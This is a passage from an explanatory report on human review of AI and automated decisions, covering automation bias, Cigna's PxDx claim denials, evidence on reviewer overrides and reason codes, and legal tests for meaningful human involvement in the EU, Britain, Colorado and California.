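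Hurrying can also make people rely more on the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts made an assessment, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. Even though they had formed their own view first, they moved on average about halfway towards the AI's assessment, and they relied on it more under time pressure.

Even a reviewer with enough time may stop looking carefully if she almost never finds an error. If a system is right 99 percent of the time and each check takes four minutes, she will see an error about once every 400 minutes, or roughly once a working day. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes mammogram readers who saw ten correct suggestions and then some wrong ones. Their accuracy collapsed when the suggestion was wrong. This is only weak evidence that the ten correct suggestions made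 them less careful, because wrong suggestions can mislead people who haven't just seen a series of correct ones.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that relying on clinicians to stay watchful is unsafe and that designers should help them do so. Sending reviewers only the cases where the AI is less reliable might help. If the AI is right in 80 percent of the cases a reviewer sees, she will meet an error about every 20 minutes, which gives her a reason to keep looking.

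Speed targets work against the reviewer. Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed payment requests for the American health insurer Cigna, said her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk being fired, according to *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). Cigna tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on each decision. Nurses could approve a payment themselves but had to send proposed denials to a doctor, and Day said their files contained more and more mistakes. In one file, for a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the error, which would otherwise almost certainly have led to a denial.

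She said some of her colleagues kept up by denying requests quickly. The recommendations in these cases came from nurses, but a speed target would put the same pressure on someone reviewing an AI system's output. Finding a mistake takes time, and a reviewer measured by the number of completed cases gets no credit for it.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna also used software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to process some claims after treatment. It compares the code for a test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis code. If Cigna's policy accepts the combination, the company pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a Cigna doctor who can sign the denial.

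In March 2023, ProPublica reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes per claim, the work would have taken 20,000 hours, or around 60 doctors working full-time for the two months. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

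One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal, but an independent doctor later found that the test had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid for it. ProPublica found a company document estimating that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna replied that the report was full of errors. According to the company, PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, nobody is refused treatment because of it, and 94 percent of the claims it checks are paid automatically. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says that the software only matches codes and uses no algorithm or AI, and that medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. In a court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors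 looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

The 94 percent figure doesn't measure how carefully doctors reviewed the other 6 percent. Whether PxDx counts as AI also doesn't matter much, because a fixed list can be wrong for a particular patient too, and only the medical director could notice before an appeal. If she sees little more than the codes the software has already compared, she can confirm that they don't match but can't tell whether the patient needed the test.

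Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits but let some of them continue with claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because the company's doctors controlled it. The judge disagreed that an algorithm could make this decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

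The judge was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025), so he made no finding on how long the doctors spent. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides then proposed, in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), to argue in writing until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. Another proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

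## On what grounds can a reviewer reject a recommendation, and what should happen next?

A reviewer may object to a recommendation's facts, its logic, the system that produced it or its effect on the person concerned. A wrong date in one file should be corrected, but a faulty rule requires a change to the system. Many organisations give reviewers no clear guidance on when to intervene, according to the EDPS. The Polish advisers who could change a job seeker's category had no such guidance.

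### Grounds for an override

Many of the examples below come from hospitals, because their record systems show alerts to staff and collect the reasons staff give for overriding them. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules and don't use AI, but a reviewer can object to an AI's recommendation on the same grounds.

The system may have used wrong or outdated data. Software can warn a doctor against a drug because the record lists an allergy the patient doesn't have. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, includes inaccurate allergy records among doctors' reasons for overriding alerts. One reliable document that contradicts the record is enough to show the mistake.

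The data may also be correct but leave out something important. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) quotes the surgeon Atul Gawande on a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that a particular person has a broken leg will predict better than the formula in that case. A reviewer can show from a single case that a fact is missing, but she also has to show that it matters.

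Deployers sometimes use a system on cases it wasn't designed or tested for. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that told doctors to assign each patient to a "primary team". One small hospital didn't have such teams, so the alert appeared for every patient. A reviewer who knows what a system is for can recognise this kind of misuse from one case, though it takes many cases to learn how often the system goes wrong.

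A system can also misapply a rule. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) mentions an alert that recommended insulin for emergency patients. Staff often overrode it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin", and researchers found that a logical error made the software miss some earlier doses. One patient's chart can show that the rule failed for that patient, but someone has to examine the rule or more charts to know whether it fails for others.

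Even correct facts may not support the conclusion. Suppose an AI correctly reports that a claimant changed her bank account twice, and concludes from this that she lied about her income. The reviewer can see, without opening another document, that the conclusion doesn't follow. This flaw doesn't show that the conclusion is false, since the claimant may still have lied.

A recommendation can also be correct by the system's own standard and still be wrong to follow. In Liu and colleagues' study, doctors overrode recommendations for blood clot prevention when patients were in palliative care or refused treatment. Doleac's simulations suggest that if judges in Virginia had always followed a sentencing algorithm, defendants under 23 would have gone to prison relatively more often. Judges may have treated youth as a reason for mercy even where the algorithm counted it only as a risk factor. A single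 case can justify such an exception, but checking whether judges make it consistently requires comparing cases.

An unfair pattern is the hardest ground to establish from a single file. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in England. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds were disproportionately affected, EDPS reports. A teacher who saw one lowered grade couldn't tell whether the algorithm had corrected an optimistic prediction or penalised a good student for her school's past results. Gaube and colleagues therefore want group fairness monitored by people who see data from many decisions. A reviewer who suspects unfairness should report it to them. If she overrides single cases on suspicion instead, she may do no better than the participants who overrode an AI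 when its explanation highlighted gender.

### Must she show that the AI is wrong?

A reviewer often finds something odd but can't prove that the recommendation is wrong. A strict deployer would make her accept the recommendation unless she could show an error, while a more permissive one would let her reject any recommendation that the evidence doesn't support.

The permissive standard protects people from accusations that nobody can support with evidence. In the Los Angeles debt cases, the company has to support its claim, so a reviewer who finds no evidence for the date of the last payment shouldn't have to prove that the claim is too old. A reviewer can't disprove a prediction that somebody will commit fraud, so under a strict standard she could almost never reject such a prediction.

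The case for strictness is that many overrides make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, described in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), staff overrides of demand forecasts were also harmful on average.

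Discretion can also introduce bias. Judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reported that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It actually rose by four, from 63 to 67 percent. EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow a fair AI's recommendations than an unfair one's.

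But the remaining 10 percent of the bail judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness, and a rule strict enough to stop their colleagues from overriding it might have stopped them too. In Pennsylvania, people who screened reports of child neglect reduced the racial gap in an algorithm's recommendations. Discretion can therefore help, but a deployer can't assume that it will.

Iakovlev and Liang give a theoretical reason for caution about rejecting a recommendation because of special circumstances. They compare an algorithm that uses many facts, the same ones for everyone, with a human who uses fewer, chosen to suit the individual. If nobody knows in advance which unusual facts matter, the algorithm tends to be more accurate, even when the person being assessed gives the human the facts that help her most. In one version, where the algorithm uses 90 percent of the facts and the human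 10 percent, this result holds with as few as 14 facts. It can fail when people do know which facts matter, as with a broken leg. The model also compares a human alone with an algorithm alone, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who sees the algorithm's recommendation. Still, it suggests that "this case is different" is a weak ground until the reviewer says which fact makes it different and why.

How strong her evidence must be also depends on how reliable the AI is. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right in cases like this one. Let *k* be how many times likelier her finding would be if the recommendation were wrong than if it were right. The odds that the recommendation is wrong are then

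*k*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If an AI is right 95 percent of the time, a finding with *k* = 5 puts the odds that its recommendation is wrong at 5 to 19, or a 21 percent chance. A finding with *k* = 30 raises the chance to 61 percent. If accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one do equal harm, only the stronger finding justifies an override. If accepting a wrong recommendation does four times as much harm, as in the earlier debt example, both findings do.

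Reviewers can rarely assign a value to *k*, but the calculation shows why no single standard fits every case. It also shows when to disregard the AI's track record. If the AI read another person's payslip, its 95 percent accuracy on correctly assembled files is almost no guide to its accuracy on this one.

The standard should also depend on what the reviewer wants to do. She should be able to hold a decision and ask for evidence by showing only that the recommendation lacks support, but she should need evidence for her own answer before replacing the recommendation with it. This would let her question a weak accusation but not replace it with a guess.

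### What the reviewer can do

A reviewer should be able to amend a recommendation when the file shows the right answer, such as a lower debt figure. She should also be able to reject one outright, but the deployer must decide what happens next. If she rejects an AI's recommendation to refuse a benefit, the office could pay the claimant or start a new assessment, and these are very different results for someone who needs the money.

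When a missing fact could change the decision, the reviewer needs the power to ask for it and to stop any automatic deadline while she waits. The claimant may go without money in the meantime, so the deployer should set a time limit and say who decides if no answer comes.

A second reviewer is most useful when a mistake would be serious or when the decision depends on judgment. She should read the file before she sees her colleague's opinion, just as a reviewer might decide before seeing the AI's. *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks organisations to have a process for reviewing or overturning a reviewer's decisions, for example if there is "one rogue human reviewer". Such a reviewer could do harm by accepting every recommendation or by overriding too many, so a second check should cover both.

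The power to suspend a whole system should belong to someone who can see its results across many cases, but reviewers need a fast way to reach that person. At one of the hospital systems that Rubins and colleagues describe, staff set an alert about certain antidepressants to appear for every adult so that they could take a screenshot more easily, then moved that version into live use by mistake. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening. Each clinician knew only that the alert was wrong for her own patient, but the team could see the same complaint coming from many clinicians, and it fixed the alert within four hours. By then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with an average of 1.5 a day after the fix.

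Suspending a system is practical only if work can continue without it. The ICO suggests having a fallback, agreeing how long it can be used while developers repair the system, and returning to manual or partly manual processing if the service fails. Without such a plan, a manager who doubts a benefits system has to either let it keep making decisions that may be wrong or stop payments.

### When agreeing takes less work

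Many procedures call for an explanation when a reviewer overrides a recommendation but not when she accepts it. EDPS notes that reviewers may have to give an explanation "if an output is rejected". Suppose checking a case takes four minutes and writing a reason takes three. A reviewer who overrides ten recommendations in a day spends half an hour writing reasons, enough time to check seven more cases. A reviewer who is unsure and has a queue to clear will find it easier to accept the recommendation.

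*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) summarises a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people rationally stop checking an AI when the time and effort of checking outweigh the risk of accepting a mistake. The person affected by a wrong decision bears most of the harm, so a reviewer may rationally check less than that person would want.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models decision-makers who are reluctant to depart from a recommendation, and finds that they follow recommendations too closely. One remedy it proposes is for the algorithm to make no recommendation when it is least certain. The reluctance can come from fear of blame. Albright found that lenient recommendations in Kentucky increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges expecting less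 blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it.

Researchers have deliberately made one choice take more effort than another to change doctors' behaviour. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes a trial in which an alert appeared when a doctor ordered antibiotics for an infection they don't help, such as an ordinary cold. If she continued, she was asked to write a reason, and the patient's record would show if she gave none. If she cancelled the order, she didn't have to write anything. A small pilot found no effect, but the larger trial reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points, according to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. This was good because the guideline behind the alert was usually right. If a deployer puts the same pressure on reviewers of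 an AI system, it will also discourage them from correcting the AI's mistakes.

### Reasons, codes and second checks

One remedy is to require a reason for every decision. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this on 129 students at an American university. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. The researchers had deliberately made four of these bad, for example by inventing a theory with fictitious references. All the students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, but only a randomly chosen half had to write a reason each time.

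Students who had to give reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent among students who did not have to. They weren't more suspicious in general, since they accepted 86 percent of the sound suggestions, compared with 81 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Many of the reasons were shallow. Students accepted bad suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for every flawed suggestion they rejected. They explained flaws best when the AI had drawn an illogical conclusion. The benefit may have come partly from slowing down. Among students who didn't accept all eight suggestions, the median decision time rose from about two minutes to five. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than most reviewers would see. Writing reasons might also become a routine after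 a few weeks.

Time is the main obstacle to requiring written reasons. A reviewer who needs four minutes per case can check 105 cases in seven hours. If she also spends three minutes writing a reason for each, she can check only 60. A deployer could require reasons only for decisions that would do serious harm if wrong, as long as the requirement applies whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the recommendation.

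Brief codes take less time, but their value depends on what they record. *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders on accurate tracking* studied a system in which doctors had to select the condition they were treating. Their selection matched the diagnosis in the patient's chart 95.2 percent of the time. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that the records at two Saudi hospitals were much less useful. Doctors gave no reason for 37.7 percent of overrides, and for another 43.3 percent they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. They typed their own reason in less than 0.5 percent of cases, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

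A useful reason code should name something another person can check, such as "income record out of date" or "rule does not apply". When the reviewer agrees with the recommendation, the code could identify the document they compared it with. Picking a code would then take about the same effort whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees, although a hurried reviewer could still pick the first one on the list.

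In sampled second review, a colleague rechecks a random share of both agreements and overrides, so most cases need no extra work. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer overrode 105 recommendations, 45 of them wrongly, and accepted 895, including 40 that were wrong. A second reader who rechecked a tenth of each group and made no mistakes would typically find four or five wrong overrides and about four missed errors. If the deployer rechecked only overrides, it would find none of the missed errors and might conclude that the reviewer should agree more often.

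None of the experiments above tested whether sampling makes the first reviewer more careful. EDPS also points out that people usually review sampled decisions after they have taken effect, which may be too late for the person concerned. The evidence for written reasons is better, but sampling is cheaper. A deployer could combine them by requiring reasons in a random share of cases, but it would have to test whether the benefit extends to cases where reasons aren't required.

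### From one objection to a repair

The ICO tells organisations to log when and why reviewers override AI decisions. In the same guidance, it also asks them to log human review decisions and the considerations behind them. A deployer that logs only overrides won't know why reviewers accepted other recommendations. The log should also record the system version and the evidence the reviewer used, so that somebody else can reconstruct the problem.

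Rubins and colleagues describe how one user's comment led to a software fix. An alert warned anaesthetists that a heart patient hadn't received a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, in the 24 hours before surgery. One user overrode it with the comment that the patient "already received beta blocker". The team checked the chart and found two doses of carvedilol, a common beta blocker missing from the software's list. After they added the drug, the alert appeared 97 percent less often.

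In that case the patient's data were correct and the software's list was wrong. If the data are wrong, someone has to correct them at the source. An override fixes one decision but may leave the false record in place, where it can cause the same mistake in the person's next application.

The comment also has to reach someone who can act on it. When staff overrode an alert about a patient's metal implant, they sometimes wrote "implant is MRI compatible", apparently expecting the scanning department to read it, but the department never received these comments. A deployer should tell reviewers who reads each comment box and how soon, especially if a patient's safety could depend on the comment.

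A log of many overrides can reveal faults that no individual reviewer would notice. *Cranky comments* reports that override comments exposed faults in 26 percent of the active alert rules in one system. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital network, accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

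Overrides of one of these alerts, which warned that a patient lacked the right isolation precautions, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no logical error and no change to the software. Interviews then showed that the network had recently stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, so the staff's routine had changed but the alert hadn't. Other frequently overridden alerts existed mainly to meet regulatory requirements. A high override count can therefore help identify alerts to investigate, but deciding what to change requires other evidence.

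Reading override comments took the team at Mass General Brigham, one of the two hospital systems in Rubins and colleagues' study, about an hour each working day, and examining cases took up to another half-hour. Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 85,886 comments in a year, and Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could summarise them. Five experts judged its summaries for eight alerts more complete than those by two physicians, and about as clear and accurate. Newer models may do better. But a single comment revealed the carvedilol fault, and a summary of common complaints could easily leave such a comment out.

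A deployer should also check overrides before using them to change the system. The ICO warns that reviewers' inappropriate actions can introduce errors into an AI system's later decisions. If a developer had retrained the bail algorithm to imitate all the judges' overrides, the algorithm would have learned mostly from judges who did worse than it did.

The reviewer should also learn what happened to her objection. Rubins and colleagues' teams tried to answer everyone who left feedback, and users were often grateful and mentioned other problems. A reply can correct the reviewer too. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* cites de Véricourt and Gurkan, who identify situations in which even a rational person never learns how accurate a machine is and keeps overruling it. The deployer should therefore tell reviewers how their overrides turned out whenever it can. Outcomes are easier to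 check after a payment than after a refusal, because a claimant who is refused the money cannot show that she would have used it honestly.

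## What does the law count as real human review?

Laws apply different tests to human review. Under the EU's AI Act, the test is whether the reviewer is able to step in. Under European data protection law, it is whether a person really made the decision, and under a new California law on dismissals, it is whether someone corroborated the AI's output. A new rule in Colorado presumes that the AI influenced the decision unless the deployer can show otherwise. None of these laws tests how many of the AI's errors the reviewer catches.

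The laws also attach different consequences to real review. The AI Act and the California law require deployers to involve a person. The data protection laws and Colorado's law instead place limits or duties on decisions that a machine makes or strongly influences, so a deployer can avoid those limits or duties by showing that a person decided independently. That gives deployers a reason to overstate what their reviewers do. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), the researcher Ben Wagner warned in 2019 of "quasi-automation", in which a person who rubber-stamps a machine's decisions can take them outside rules written for purely automated ones.

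### Able to step in: the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or assess benefit claims. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. She must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system.

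Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Polish job centres whose managers forbade advisers to change a job seeker's category would fail the authority requirement, and the Basque courts whose judges couldn't interpret a risk score would fail the training requirement. Article 26 doesn't mention time for review, although "support" could reasonably include it. A deployer that controls the system's automatic logs must also keep them for at least six months. These logs record how the system operated, but they needn't show what the reviewer read or why she agreed.

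Both articles are about what a reviewer is able to do, and they don't generally require anyone to approve each decision before it takes effect. The main exception is identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

A deployer could therefore comply by training its staff and giving them a working override button, even if nobody ever used it. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment were free to reject any recommendation but still accepted many wrong ones. An inspector who checked only their qualifications and powers would have found no problem.

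The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and most global companies now have until December 2027 to comply, according to *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026). McClune complains that nobody says how to provide this oversight or exactly who should do it. The Act leaves the choice of person to the deployer, but a deployer that chooses badly can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a large company, the maximum is the higher of the two.

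### Who really decided: the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A deployer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the deployer relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

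The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a decision can still be "solely" automated when an employee clicks "approve", because a token gesture doesn't count as human review. They say the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan.

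Without this ruling, an applicant could have been left without protection. The lender could say that a person had decided, while the agency, which alone knew how it had calculated the score, could say that it had made no decision. The duty falls on the organisation that decides about the person, whoever built the model, as the compliance consultant Hennis (2026) argues in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*. But after SCHUFA, the supplier of a score may be such an organisation too.

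It is hard to tell when a lender draws strongly on a score. If a system is right 98 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98 percent of the time, and so will a reviewer who copies it in all but a random 2 percent of cases. A court couldn't tell these reviewers apart just by how often they followed the score. It would need evidence of what they did before they agreed.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked for such evidence in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The company said that specialists on its risk team had examined the flags. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown the specialists' role to be much more than symbolic, partly because it hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge they had. Deployers therefore have reason to keep proof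 of what their reviewers contribute, because a court may not take their word for it.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far, for automated decisions about its drivers that no human had reviewed. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings. They suspended accounts for suspected fraud and permanently closed some whose ratings stayed low, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

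The authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers that software was making these decisions. Uber is appealing and considers the fine disproportionate. It says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation. The authority fined Uber for decisions in which it found no human involvement, so the 2023 judgment is a better guide to how good a reviewer must be.

### "Meaningful" involvement in Britain

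Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if no person has meaningful involvement in it. It doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A reviewer who adds nothing to a profile is therefore unlikely to count as meaningfully involved. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it.

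Failing the test matters less in Britain than in the EU, because British deployers may now make significant decisions by machine on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. Article 22B still tightly limits decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under the main conditions, set out in Article 22C, the deployer must inform the person about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and let her obtain human intervention.

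A deployer can therefore skip meaningful review before a decision if it gives people the right to ask for it afterwards. This saves work in the many cases where nobody objects, but it protects only people who realise something has gone wrong. In Michigan, many of the people accused of fraud through MIDAS never saw the questionnaire.

When DWP refuses a benefit advance, its checks would probably pass the test, because the employee doesn't know the model's rating and so can't copy it. DWP's automatic approvals are harder to classify, because a decision in someone's favour can also have a legal effect. Article 22D lets ministers settle such questions by regulation, including by declaring that a particular kind of review does or doesn't count as meaningful. Such regulations could give deployers certainty, but they could also make a weak form of review lawful.

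### The duty to inquire

British officials also have an older duty, whether or not they use computers, to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock described this duty in a case about Tameside council, near Manchester. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council to go ahead with a plan to abolish selective grammar schools, which its newly elected leaders wanted to keep. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the minister.

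The argument for applying Tameside to AI is that an official doesn't meet this duty if she adopts advice she can't assess. If the legal question is whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit, an official who asks only whether the system recommends refusal has asked the wrong question. If the recommendation depends on a disputed income figure and she never looks for the payslip, she has also failed to inform herself. On this view, she needs to know enough about the case to assess the recommendation, and somebody in her department needs to know enough about the system.

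A 2020 judgment on a different duty supports the second part. South Wales Police had used facial recognition in public places without finding out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The developer had kept details of its training data confidential. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its legal duty to consider equality, and that the developer's commercial secrecy didn't excuse it. A court could apply the same reasoning to an official who can't inquire into an AI's advice because the supplier won't explain it.

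But Tameside sets a low bar. Officials largely decide how much to investigate. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court confirmed that judges should step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. An official who opened the file and checked the main facts might meet the duty even if a better reviewer would have found the error. The duty also covers only public bodies, so it can't help someone turned down by a private employer or lender.

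### A score that somebody saw: Colorado

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 applies from 1 January 2027 and replaces an earlier AI law that never took effect, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions in fields such as hiring, lending, housing, insurance, health care and public benefits. To materially influence a decision, a tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. A tool can meet this test even if a person always makes the final decision.

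Outsiders have difficulty proving that a score affected someone's judgment. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted a rule in November 2026 that shifts the burden of proof. The rule presumes that a tool's score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the deployer looked at it before or during the decision. This presumption fits the MIT Solve experiment, in which seeing the AI's verdict made evaluators much more likely to agree with it.

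A deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to conduct their own review. It can also point to decisions that went against the output. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), an August draft offered two versions of the test, which differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut.

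In the rule's hiring example, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

Most recruiters don't interview everyone, and they may use the score to decide whom to interview. A recruiter with 300 ranked applicants and a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each. If she reads only the top 20 applications, her employer may have good evidence of independent review for those 20 people but none for the other 280, who would have the strongest reason to complain.

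Hiding the score from reviewers would avoid the presumption as Staney describes it, but the law might still apply. DWP's reviewers never see the model's rating, yet the model influences which claimants they investigate. In Colorado, someone could still argue that such a model materially influenced the outcome, although they could not rely on the presumption.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* also exempts tools that only summarise, organise or present information for human review, as long as they don't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A deployer might therefore switch off the score and keep an AI-written summary. That could help a reviewer think for herself, but a summary that mentions two missed payments and omits the hospital stay that explains them can influence her as much as a low score. Whether such a summary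 contains an "inference" may become important.

If the presumption stands, the deployer must follow the rest of the law. An employer must explain the tool's role to a rejected job applicant within 30 days. If she asks for a human to review the decision, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, and AI may not assist in it. This keeps the second reviewer from relying on the same system, a protection that none of the other laws here clearly guarantees. But Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* points out that the right applies only where human review is "commercially reasonable".

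Business groups think the rules go too far. In a letter, the US Chamber of Commerce asked the state to narrow the presumption and give companies at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The rules aren't final yet, and companies face little immediate risk. Staney reports that a court order in a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated.

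### Corroboration in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output to make the decision. This gives the reviewer a legal veto that a manager can't take away.

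According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the reviewer can corroborate the system's output with personnel files, managers' evaluations, peer reviews, work samples or witness interviews. The weakness is that she can also use data that the system itself collected or used. A much stronger earlier version would have required an "independent investigation" whenever an employer used an output to help make such a decision, according to an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 947*. Legislators later limited the duty to cases where the employer relied primarily on the output, and then removed the investigation requirement.

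Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for three hours. A manager opens the scanner log, sees three idle hours and confirms the recommendation. She hasn't learned whether the scanner was broken or the worker was helping an injured colleague, which she could have quickly found out by asking the worker. Checking the log can catch errors in how the system used its data, but not errors in the data or facts that the data leave out.

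A supervisor's power to override a system may tell us little about whether anyone reviews its decisions, as Amazon's case shows. According to SmarterArticles, a lawyer for the company wrote in 2018 that its system automatically generated warnings and terminations over productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that a system dismissed anyone automatically and said that supervisors could override it. About 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. The public figures don't include how often a supervisor intervened.

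SB 947 doesn't define "primarily", so employers may argue that a system was only one factor among several. The law makes this harder by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that it used a system to make the decision. The employer must then show that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer that did rely primarily on a system must also tell the employee so in writing and state that a person corroborated the output. Legislators removed independent contractors from the bill, so it doesn't protect drivers with that status when an app deactivates their accounts.

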